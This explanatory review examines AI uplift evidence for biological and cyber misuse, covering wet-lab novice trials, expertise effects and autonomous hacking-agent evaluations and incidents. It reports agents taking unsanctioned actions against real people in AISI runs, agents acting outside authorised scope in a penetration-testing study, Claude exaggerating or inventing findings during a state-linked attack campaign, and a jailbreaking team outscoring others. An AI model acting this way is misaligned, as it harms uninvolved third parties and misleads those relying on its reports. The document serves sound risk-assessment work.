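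Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the cloning task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and then join them in the laboratory. Of the 77 participants with models, 60 requested materials, and Active Site had counted 56 of these as choosing correctly. Only 12 went on to make the correct plasmids. By that count, about four in five of those who chose correctly failed at the laboratory work, which looked like good evidence that the problem was a lack of practical skill.

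But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. Of the 60 people, 27 had used a wrong combination and four had used the right pieces but the wrong method. The other 29 had used an approach that could have worked. Since 12 of them succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%, compared with 21% on the original count.

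Choosing the pieces means comparing sequences, which takes no manual skill and which a language model might be expected to do well. If 31 of the 60 went wrong at this step, much of the failure can be attributed to the advice the novices were getting, or to how they asked for it, rather than to their manual skill.

The 31 people who chose incorrectly might have failed at the bench anyway. They may also have been less capable than those who chose correctly, in which case 41% is too high for the whole group. That figure comes from only 29 people, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 26% to 59%. These counts also cover only people with models. The internet-only group faced the same choice without them and finished cloning slightly more often, so the models' advice was apparently no better than what people could work out for themselves, though it wasn't necessarily worse.

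If all 60 had used a workable approach and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the cloning task, or 32% instead of 16%. If the number who completed the whole core sequence had also doubled, from 4 to 8, the difference from the other group would still have been far from statistically significant. Better advice could therefore have doubled the success rate for cloning without changing the trial's main result.

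Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and recommend the correct pieces and method where a mid-2025 model got both wrong. Badly written prompts also worsened the 2025 models' answers much more. This second improvement may matter more to novices, who often don't know which details to include. *ABC-Bench* (2026) provides similar evidence. It tests biology tasks that also require software skills, and leading models match or exceed human experts on it, including at designing DNA fragments. None of this shows that novices would complete the cloning task more often with the new models.

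### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The trial gives some support to both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. Olvera holds that people learn laboratory skills through hands-on mentorship, which builds the muscle memory and sense memory that delicate procedures need. The low completion rates fit this view, as does the novices' preference for YouTube, where they could at least watch someone else do the work.

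Jia and colleagues reply that basic laboratory skills are well documented and that many procedures tolerate a fair number of mistakes. The cell culture results are good evidence for this view. People usually learn from a mentor how to keep cells free of contamination and how to judge by eye whether the cells are healthy, yet 55% of the internet-only group managed the task without a teacher. This weakens the claim that untrained people can't learn such skills alone. It also makes models look less important, because these people had no model.

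Sceptics can answer that cell culture was only one of three core tasks, and that most participants failed the other two. Active Site also did not require participants to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's historical cases suggest that organisations struggle most with this kind of work, which the trial did not test. However, participants had only 156 hours, and a determined person could spend much longer.

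In the reanalysis, bad advice from the model explains some failures that people had blamed on a lack of practical skill, which seems to favour Jia and colleagues. But the novice's inexperience may also have contributed to these failures, because an experienced biologist would probably have noticed that the advice was wrong. Recognising a bad answer is part of what sceptics mean by tacit knowledge. Jia and colleagues could reply that a novice needs less expert judgement if the model stops making the mistake.

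It is hard to say how often a novice would still need that judgement. In April 2025, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* that models were gaining "a concerning amount of practical knowledge". He was talking about the Virology Capabilities Test, which Epoch AI considers more informative than other biology tests, partly because it targets tacit knowledge. OpenAI's o3 had outscored nearly all the virologists on that test. Active Site's participants with models could use o3, but most of these participants still failed at cloning. The trial's organisers suggest this is partly because novices may not notice when an answer is incomplete.

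A newer test suggests that models also have gaps in judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the criteria for the right decision. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint often brought out the knowledge they needed. A novice, unlike an expert, probably couldn't supply such a hint. However, the criteria reflect what one laboratory decided, and another choice might sometimes have been just as good.

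### Trials that arrive late

The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. In a post for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, one of the trial's co-authors says that people who can run such a trial well are harder to find than money. The co-author does not think money is the main obstacle, since the Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million and another set of biology tests $2.9 million.

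Time is a more serious problem, because AI companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and participants got access to two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, partway through. The last session was in August 2025, and the paper came out in February 2026. By December 2026, the models that most participants had used for most of the trial were well over a year old.

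It is hard to know how long such a result will stay true. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They found that 44% had expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remained, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had become stronger. Most of the expired findings described failures that no longer occur in newer models, and the bad cloning advice seems to be a failure of this kind. But Queen and Zou could rerun their tests automatically, whereas Active Site's result also depends on what people do with the advice, and people may change more slowly than models, or get better at using them.

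The METR author proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that developers apply to every model. This would work only where a company can tighten safeguards after release, so it would not protect against a dangerous open-weight model. The author also sees the forecasts as one of the trial's main benefits. Several people lowered their estimates of current risk because the result surprised them, and the internet-only success rates give later trials a baseline.

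No randomised laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have come out by early December 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, describes the laboratory evidence as mixed and suggests that models may help much more with digital work. Reflection's study of Beam used only written plans, though the *Beam Model Technical Report* says that the company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. Active Site intends to repeat its trial and suggests that the method could also suit people with more training, such as PhD students. The critique *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more and will come first, but there seems to be no comparable laboratory trial with experts.

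The UK AI Security Institute reached a more worrying conclusion about novices. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute's December 2025 report as finding, from internal studies, that novices with an LLM "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks". The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* goes further, describing this as work that "would previously have been out of reach". Neither statement includes the number of participants or a success rate for a group without models. The missing comparison matters because more than half of Active Site's internet-only group succeeded at a task that many would have called out of reach for a novice.

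A repeat of Active Site's trial at the same size could miss a substantial improvement. It would have a good chance of detecting a rise in core completions from 6.6% to about 22%, but not a rise to 13%. If better advice raised cloning success to the 32% suggested by the reanalysis while the internet-only group stayed at 18%, the organisers would need about 146 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly twice as many as they had in 2025.

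## Does the user's expertise change the result?

Active Site's volunteers were all beginners at lab work, so the trial could not show how much the same models would have helped a trained biologist. Several other studies included trained people, but their results seem to conflict, partly because "expertise" covers two separate skills and partly because there is more than one way to measure who gains most.

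### Knowing the field and knowing the model

A user can know a lot about virology and little about language models, or the reverse. Knowledge of the field helps a person ask the right question, supply the details that matter and notice a wrong answer. Skill with AI helps them get the most useful answers the model can give, for example by prompting clearly, uploading a photograph or asking for more detail after a vague reply.

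Expertise in biology and skill with language models don't always go together. In its 2024 trial, OpenAI found that about half of the students used language models every day, while very few of the biologists did. The biologists asked GPT-4 more detailed questions. Comparing these groups therefore means comparing both skills at once.

The answer also depends on whether we measure how well people do with a model or how much the model adds. An experienced virologist with a model will usually do better than a beginner with the same model, but would have done better without it too. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* gives an example. In the internet-only group, people with higher scores for nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture (an odds ratio of 1.95). The estimate for people with models was similar, at 1.84, though not statistically significant.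 The study found no sign that reasoning ability changed the benefit from the models (P = 0.90), so people with higher scores apparently kept about the same lead.

### Which measure answers which question

Suppose that a model raises novices' chance of completing a difficult task from 2% to 6%, and experts' chance from 30% to 45%.

| Group | Without the model | With the model | Ratio | Difference |
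|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 2% | 6% | 3 | 4 points |
| Experts | 30% | 45% | 1.5 | 15 points |

Novices gain more as a ratio and experts gain more in percentage points, so "who gets more uplift?" has no single answer.

The difference in success rates with and without the model is the right measure of how many more attempts will succeed. Out of 1,000 attempts by each group, the model adds 40 successes among the novices and 150 among the experts.

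The ratio is more useful for updating an existing estimate of risk. If analysts previously expected novices to carry out one successful attack in a century, and the number of attempts stays the same, they should now expect three.

The final success rates, 6% for novices and 45% for experts, show who is most likely to succeed with the model, which neither measure does. A company deciding which users to vet most carefully might care most about these rates, since an expert with the model is still more than seven times as likely to succeed as a novice with it.

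To know what kind of attacker to look for, investigators also need to know how many novices and experts make attempts. If 1,000 novices and 100 experts try, the model raises the number who succeed from 20 to 60 among novices and from 30 to 45 among experts. Novices go from 40% of successful attackers to 57%, even though their success rate rises by only 4 percentage points, compared with 15 for experts.

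### What the subgroup results show

In OpenAI's study, GPT-4 improved biologists' accuracy more than students' (by 0.88 points against 0.25), but only the biologists had a version that didn't refuse requests. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, and OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the groups.

The comparison was also very imprecise, because each of the four groups had about 25 people. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two gains would be about 1.6 points, which is larger than the observed difference of 0.63.

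The students gained less on average, but their gains varied somewhat between tasks. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 reached the level of biologists who had only the internet. OpenAI also checked whether people who were already frequent users of language models benefited more from GPT-4. It found no effect on accuracy, though the samples were again small.

Some readers take RAND's study to show that expertise matters more than access to a model. Besides the 12 ordinary teams, Mouton and colleagues ran three unusual teams, all with access to a model, on one of the four scenarios. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or LLMs. They scored 2.12 and 1.25 for viability, the third-lowest and lowest scores in the study, while the ordinary teams on the same scenario scored between 2.37 and 3.57. The third team, which was skilled at jailbreaking, scored 5.24,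 the highest of all.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's makeup seemed to explain more of the variation in scores than its access to a model. That is a fair reading of the scores, but it doesn't show how much the model helped. The two inexperienced teams might have done better or even worse without a model, and no team of the same kind worked with only the internet for comparison.

The winning team had no background in biology or operations, but its members made up for this by reading carefully. Their win also makes it less clear that expertise decided the results, so a person's initial training does not fully predict what they will know after 80 hours of work.

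Active Site tested whether experience changed how much participants benefited from models, and found no significant effect of earlier experience with biology (P = 0.27) or with LLMs (P = 0.12). But the tests covered only cell culture, because too few participants succeeded at the harder tasks. Also, 84% of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience, so the tests compared beginners with slightly more experienced beginners.

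These tests could have missed even a large difference. If the organisers had split their 153 participants in half by experience, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the halves' gains would have been about 30 percentage points either way. The tests also use odds, which can obscure differences in percentage points. A model that doubled everyone's odds of success would raise a 2% chance to 3.9% and a 30% chance to 46%. A test based on odds would correctly find no difference by expertise, although one group gained 2 points and the other 16.

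Detecting a difference between two groups' gains generally takes about four times as many people as detecting a single gain of the same size, because the comparison combines the errors in four success rates instead of two and, for a given total, each rate comes from half as many people. In the invented example, showing that experts gain more points than novices would take about 350 people in each of four groups, or 1,400 in all. No uplift study in biology has had close to that many participants.

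### Generalists against specialists with Mythos 5

The most striking result about expertise comes from the crop-protection exercise in Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5. Six biologists with PhD-level training each worked with an expert in using LLMs. Three of the biologists specialised in plant diseases, and two of these were world-leading experts on the disease in question or on resistance to it. The other three were general microbiologists. Each pair had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to design a complete strategy for protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease, and the rules called for a new approach. Independent experts graded the strategies.

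Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that model access had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". It also called the exercise its strongest single piece of evidence that Mythos 5 might be nearing CB-2, the threshold for replacing scarce experts. However, it concluded that the model was still below CB-2.

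Six teams is a very small sample. If all six had been equally good and the order had been luck, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five. The result is therefore compatible with Anthropic's interpretation, which predicts equally good teams, but also with specialists keeping an advantage. If a specialist team with the model still had a 60% chance of beating a generalist one, generalists would take the top two places about 12% of the time under a standard statistical model of rankings. With a 70% chance, they would do so about 7% of the time. The exercise makes a large specialist advantage unlikely, but a modest one remains quite possible.

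The lack of teams without AI is a more serious problem. To show that a model closes a gap between specialists and generalists, we need to know how big the gap was. Let g0 and g1 be the generalists' average scores without and with the model, and s0 and s1 the specialists'. The amount by which the model narrows the gap is

(g1 − g0) − (s1 − s0)

Anthropic measured only how generalists and specialists scored with the model, so we can't tell whether it closed a gap between them. If both groups scored 80 with the model, but specialists would have scored 60 without it and generalists 40, then it closed a gap of 20 points. If both would have scored 60 without it, there was no gap to close. The second case is plausible because a task that calls for a new approach may favour people who are less attached to the usual ones.

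For chemistry, however, Anthropic writes in the same system card that "the more expertise and model elicitation, the more capability the model provided". Chemical weapons specialists who red-teamed the model rated its help at or near specialist level, while PhD chemists without that background mostly rated it as moderate.

This evidence is also thin, because the ratings came from users, and an expert may give a higher rating simply because they asked better questions. Anthropic did run a trial with a comparison group, in which seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. A trial of this size can show that a model helps, since the probability of all seven outscoring all three by chance would be 1 in 120. But showing that the help increases with expertise would require an internet-only group at each level of expertise, which this trial did not have. The remark also combines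 expertise with elicitation, so we can't tell which mattered more.

Both findings may be right. The biologists had partners who knew how to get good work out of a model, whereas the chemists in the trial worked alone. All the biologists also had enough training to recognise many bad answers. So a model might make up for a lack of specialist knowledge but not for a lack of scientific training. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to bridge gaps between disciplines. If so, the main concern is general microbiologists, who far outnumber world-leading specialists.

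In Anthropic's trial of attack scenarios, each of five teams had a biologist with a PhD, someone with operational experience and a skilled LLM user. An attacker would have to put together a similar team, and each of these teams' plans had at least one critical gap.

### Why models alone often beat the people using them

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with a model often did worse than the model by itself.

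| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench (biology research questions) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best |

The organisers' main explanation is that novices relied on the models too little. About 83% of those with models tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Checking improves a score only if the person can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Some people may also have used weaker models than they could have, since only 11% used Claude Opus 4, which became available halfway through.

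A formula shows when a user improves on a model. Let q be the chance that the model's answer is right, k the chance that the user keeps a right answer, and f the chance that the user corrects a wrong one. The user's accuracy is

q × k + (1 − q) × f

Suppose a novice keeps 80% of right answers and corrects 5% of wrong ones, while an expert keeps 95% and corrects 30%.

| Model alone | Novice with the model | Expert with the model |
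|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.5% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 72.5% | 88.5% |

With the weaker model, the expert raises the score by 12.5 points and the novice lowers it by 7.5. With the stronger model, even the expert lowers the score slightly, because the model makes so few mistakes that the expert has more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one than to fix an error. These numbers are invented, but trained people may already be having a similar effect. In the virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview, the biologists who used the model made slightly more critical errors than the model did alone.

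Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, was the clearest exception. The organisers think going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended problems. A few participants found exam questions posted in full online, which could also explain the exception and led the organisers to stop collecting data on that test early.

The gap between novices and models on the other tests suggests that uplift trials can understate how much a model will eventually help its users. People failed to get the help that was available, or got it and discarded it. They could do better with the same model by learning when to trust it, or by using software that hands the whole task to the model and returns a finished answer. An attacker next year might get more from a 2025 model than the volunteers did in 2025.

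But experts wrote the questions in this comparison, whereas a novice working on a real project would have to supply the relevant details alone. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5's performance dropped quickly when users steered it badly, and that its protocols stayed superficial until an expert refined them. Better software may close the gap between novices and experts on well-defined problems long before it helps users who can't define the problem themselves.

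It is also unclear how much practice with AI helps. In Active Site's trial, use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the pieces of words that models process). Of the people with models, 40% never uploaded an image, though a photograph is an obvious way to ask whether cells look healthy. Neither heavier use nor more images predicted success at cell culture. Four hours of training may not have taught people to use the models well, however much they used them. Users may need less skill in future, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models' advice had become more accurate by 2026, leaving fewer mistakes to catch.

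### Who takes part

Trained people might seem the obvious group to study next in a laboratory, and there are several reasons why researchers seldom do.

Experts are hard to recruit in large numbers. Few working scientists could spare the eight weeks of daily sessions that Active Site's trial required. In the invented example, detecting the experts' rise from 30% to 45% would take about 160 people per group, compared with about 370 for the novices. But 320 available specialists in total are much harder to find than 740 beginners.

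Experts also differ more from one another than novices do. Someone three years into a laboratory career and the head of a laboratory may both count as experts, and more of the stronger ones could end up in one group by chance. To avoid this, researchers can have each expert do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, and compare that person's two results. Half of the participants start with the model. This design requires two tasks of equal difficulty, though, and people may apply what they learned in the first task to the second.

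Another obstacle is finding a task that is hard enough. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends a procedure that almost nobody can complete without AI, because a trial cannot detect uplift among people who would have succeeded anyway. Even among the beginners at Los Alamos, four of the five without AI completed the first stage on their first attempt. A trained biologist would probably find most safe, standard procedures easy. The organisers suggest making a task harder by limiting time, leaving out materials or mislabelling samples. These changes would test problem-solving without introducing a more dangerous procedure, but they may also make the task less like anything an attacker would face.

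Making a task harder for experts by bringing it closer to a real weapon would raise security problems. OpenAI said that every repeat of its written trial would expose a new group of people to information about biological threats. It accepted only US citizens and permanent residents, ran criminal background checks, and took away the biologists' phones during sessions. Similar practical training would presumably require stricter precautions, since participants would leave with skills as well as information.

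Volunteers at any level may also behave differently from attackers. Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. In the trial of novices on written and coding tasks, most of those who did the written tasks were staff on hourly pay with no reward for performance. The organisers saw this as protection against cheating, but it also gave participants little reason to keep working on a problem they had failed to solve. One of RAND's internet-only teams used the first page of its attack plan to dispute the premise of its scenario. Mouton and colleagues suspected that this team had underperformed, which would have made the models look more helpful by comparison.

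Greater motivation could raise or lower the uplift. A determined person might eventually find the answer without a model, which would raise p0 and shrink the benefit. They might also keep questioning the model until its advice worked, which would raise p1. Some people in OpenAI's trial who had GPT-4 never used it. An attacker might not use a model either, unless they had already decided to plan the attack with AI.

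How volunteers are selected also affects results. OpenAI screened out people with criminal records, Los Alamos recruited its own employees, and Active Site's participants attended 37 of 39 sessions on average. These are reliable people working openly, in a stocked laboratory or with a proctor nearby. Attackers may be more driven, but also more isolated, erratic and afraid of being caught. Paying volunteers more would not make them resemble attackers in all these ways.

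## What can a user do when the model carries out a cyberattack itself?

Active Site's volunteers had to do every step of the laboratory work by hand, and most of them failed. A cyberattack takes place on computers, so a model can carry out the steps as well as explain them. It does this as an agent, meaning that software lets it run commands, read the results and decide what to try next, for hours if necessary. A user may therefore not need the skill to follow the instructions.

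A model can reach "Critical", OpenAI's highest threshold for cyber risk, by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when someone has given it only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

### What the user still has to do

The user normally chooses the target, finds a model that will cooperate, sets up its tools and pays for the computing. Some agents also need a first way in, such as a stolen password. Afterwards, somebody has to turn the access into money or damage. For a single target, the chance of success is roughly

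p = t × m × d

where t is the chance that the user gets the agent to a point from which it can work, m the chance that it finishes the attack from there, and d the chance that defenders don't stop it in time. Most tests of agents measure only m. An agent that always finished would still succeed against just 1% of targets if t and d were both 10%.

A user can run an agent against many targets. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so someone with a 1% chance against each target has a 95% chance of breaking into at least one of 300. In a trial with one target per participant, the same person would fail 99% of the time. Attempts aren't fully independent, since a weakness in the agent could make it fail everywhere, but uplift in cybersecurity depends on how many attacks a person can run as well as how often each one works.

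The user doesn't always choose the target, either. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one hacking challenge 122 times in July 2026, with some safety filters off and the agents able to access the open internet. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A criminal might not mind, but an agent that attacks strangers unprompted could get its user caught.

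### Trials with people

Meta ran an early uplift trial for *CyberSecEval 3* (2024), its security tests for the Llama 3 models. The participants were 62 Meta employees, half of them experienced in offensive security. They first attempted a hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with the internet and Llama 3 405B. The model did not significantly increase how much of the attack either novices or experts completed, even though everyone used it second, when about an hour of practice should already have improved their results. Participants used the model mainly as an adviser, so the trial is poor evidence about agents.

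*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared people hacking with and without an AI agent. The study paired 40 participants by their experience in penetration testing (authorised hacking to find weaknesses). One randomly chosen member of each pair used Claude Code, a coding agent, running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the other worked without any LLM. Each participant had eight hours to break into the same simulated network, which had an outer zone reachable from outside and internal networks behind it. Experts scored each weakness a participant demonstrated from 1 to 8 points, depending on severity.

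| Measure | With the agent | Without an LLM | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Took at least one action outside the authorised scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The person with the agent scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand. The gain in internal access was 50 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 24 to 76 if we ignore the pairing. This gain is much larger than any in Active Site's laboratory trial. However, the highest individual score, 158, came from someone without an LLM.

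Yu and colleagues conclude that people and agents together can get further than either alone. The comparison with people alone supports this well, but the comparison with the agent alone rests on one run. That run failed to reach the internal network, but so did seven of the 20 people who had the agent. If these users had contributed nothing and the agent had a 65% chance of getting in, a single run without a user would still have failed 35% of the time.

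The records of what people did provide better evidence. All 20 people began by handing the agent the whole task, but together they then intervened 1,131 times, about once every eight and a half minutes each. In nearly half of these interventions they told the agent what to do next, and in about a fifth they restrained it. People who intervened more often tended to score higher, although they may have been more skilled or motivated.

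The actions outside the authorised scope matter more to a professional tester, who could lose a client over them, than to a criminal, who has no authorisation in the first place. An employer might therefore see a mixed benefit in the trial, while someone assessing misuse should give more weight to the rise in internal access.

The trial doesn't establish what a complete beginner could do. All 40 participants gained a foothold in the outer zone, including the 20 without an LLM, so either none was a complete beginner or that part was easy. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) looks more directly at novices but has only one subject, who learned to use an agent over almost a year and then attempted five challenges from a competition that 29 others had entered. With a single case, nobody can tell how much of the result came from that learning.

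Skill with AI may matter a lot when the model carries out the attack. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that in a live hacking competition, people with little hacking experience but strong AI skills scored competitively, while people with intermediate hacking experience who were new to AI solved few challenges. These skills were not assigned at random, so people who are good with AI may also be better programmers.

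### The simulated networks

Most of the recent evidence comes from agents working without a user. AISI tests them on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model has to link many steps into one attack. In the first two ranges, the models started with access to a small, undefended company network. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that testers also gave the models explicit instructions. These tests therefore skipped the user's first jobs, choosing a target and getting in.

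The easier range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. A newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 and also solved the second range, "Cooling Tower", according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", with the security company SpecterOps. It imitates a firm doing sensitive research and has stronger security, with no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. Constantin (2026) gives the counts in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

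| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

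The gap between 3 and 6 out of 10 could easily be due to chance, though the newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. The Zero Energy results are much more certain, because 12 successes in 12 runs would be surprising if the true success rate were below about 74%.

Small improvements can cause such sudden jumps because, as with the virology protocols, one critical failure ruins the whole attempt. Suppose all 32 steps of The Last Ones are equally difficult and independent, and the agent completes each with probability r. It finishes the range with probability r^32. A 30% success rate corresponds to an r of about 96.3%, and a 60% rate to about 98.4%, so an increase of about two percentage points in reliability on each step doubles the number of completed attacks.

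The same calculation shows how a user could help. If a user corrected half of the agent's failures, r would rise from 96.3% to about 98.2%, and the success rate would rise from 30% to about 55%. A user can't raise the success rate of a model that already finishes every run. Yu and colleagues' participants may have been useful partly because their agent was weaker than the best ones, and the value of a skilled user on this kind of task may fall quickly as agents improve.

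Models are quickly becoming able to complete longer cyber tasks. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task they could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. That rate is equivalent to an almost sixfold increase each year. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were ahead of this trend.

### What the ranges leave out

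Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists AISI's reservations about Zero Energy. Its machines had automated protection, but there were no security staff or AI system to respond to an attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected internal systems without breaking into the outer ones, which removed part of the intended problem.

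Some of these differences make a real attack harder, but others could make it easier. Many organisations have forgotten accounts and old software, but Zero Energy had neither. Martin (2026) recounts in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from four companies reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

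The lack of active defenders is probably the most serious omission. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evading detection, up from 51%. Nearly all the improvement was therefore in skills that the ranges already reward, rather than in evasion, which matters most when defenders are active. Irregular still thought that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although the model didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. This is compatible with AISI's result, because "hardened" can describe very different levels of security and Zero Energy had no active defenders.

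### From a model's score to a user's uplift

A range has no comparison group, so its results don't provide p0. The same score is therefore compatible with different uplifts for different users. If an agent solves a weakly defended network 60% of the time, the uplift could be nearly 60 percentage points for a beginner who would never have managed it alone. A professional team that breaks into such networks 90% of the time would gain nothing in success rate, though it might save weeks of work.

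Prices have the same limitation. Zorz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. These are small sums for access to a company's research network. To measure uplift, we would also need to know how much time and money the same user would have to spend without the model, whether by doing the work themselves, using existing tools or hiring someone.

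A range score has one advantage over a model's score on a biology exam, which is that nobody has to guess whether a person could follow the model's advice, because the agent has actually carried out the attack. A user with the same model, tools and starting position could let the agent run unaided and do about as well, so the score is close to a minimum for what that user could achieve against that network. AISI notes that a person steering the agent might improve on it. But AISI's staff had a cooperative model and a working set-up from the start, and a beginner may be unable to reproduce those conditions. The score also doesn't measure whether people can get past the safeguards on the public versions.

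AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. To do so, it could give one group of beginners the Zero Energy models. They would have to set up the agent themselves and choose among several networks, only some of them vulnerable. A second group would have ordinary hacking tools and no LLM. Adding a few professional defenders would make the trial much more expensive, but it would give the first decent estimates of t and d.

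### What real attacks show

Reports of real misuse involve live targets, real defenders and users with their own motives, all of which simulations leave out. The best-known early reports came from Anthropic. In August 2025 it described a criminal who sold ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) and seemed unable to build or repair its main components without Claude. That November it described a group, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, that had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, but said the model sometimes exaggerated or invented its findings.

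Only the ransomware case is close to evidence that a low-skilled person did something they couldn't have done before, but Anthropic judged the seller's ability from conversations that outsiders can't read. The espionage group evidently had skilled people already, so its case is better evidence that agents let skilled people attack more targets at once.

By late 2026, sources outside the AI companies had confirmed that attackers were using agents widely. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agent software originally written for authorised testing. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining this software with cheap open models or illegally resold access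 to commercial ones. The FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one such tool, Artex, which was reportedly also used in a breach at the European Commission.

This confirms the use of agents, but the NCSC describes their effect more modestly. It found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. Compared with people working without them, the agents were faster, more thorough and cheaper to run at scale. They were also noisy and easy to detect, which fits Irregular's finding on evasion, though the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing what they want.

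So far, then, uplift for a typical attacker seems to consist mostly of more attempts for the same money. The NCSC's comparison doesn't show how much people with less skill gain. A tool that adds nothing to what a typical criminal can do might still bring a beginner up to the same standard, and readers can rarely tell from an incident report whether the attacker was a beginner or a typical criminal.

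AI-assisted attacks can also increase without an increase in the total number of attacks. On 3 November, three weeks before the NCSC's announcement, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of weaknesses that software makers were finding. Both observations could be true if many attackers had switched to agents for attacks they would have made anyway. In an invented example, if the total stays at 1,000 attacks a month while the share using AI rises from 5% to 30%, AI-assisted attacks rise sixfold.

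A case report can't resolve this, because nobody observes what the same attacker would have done without the model. The ransomware seller might have given up, or bought a finished product from another criminal. Developers also see only the users they catch on their own services, so they miss people running open models on their own machines. A beginner whose agent achieves nothing probably leaves no report, since investigators are drawn to successful attacks.

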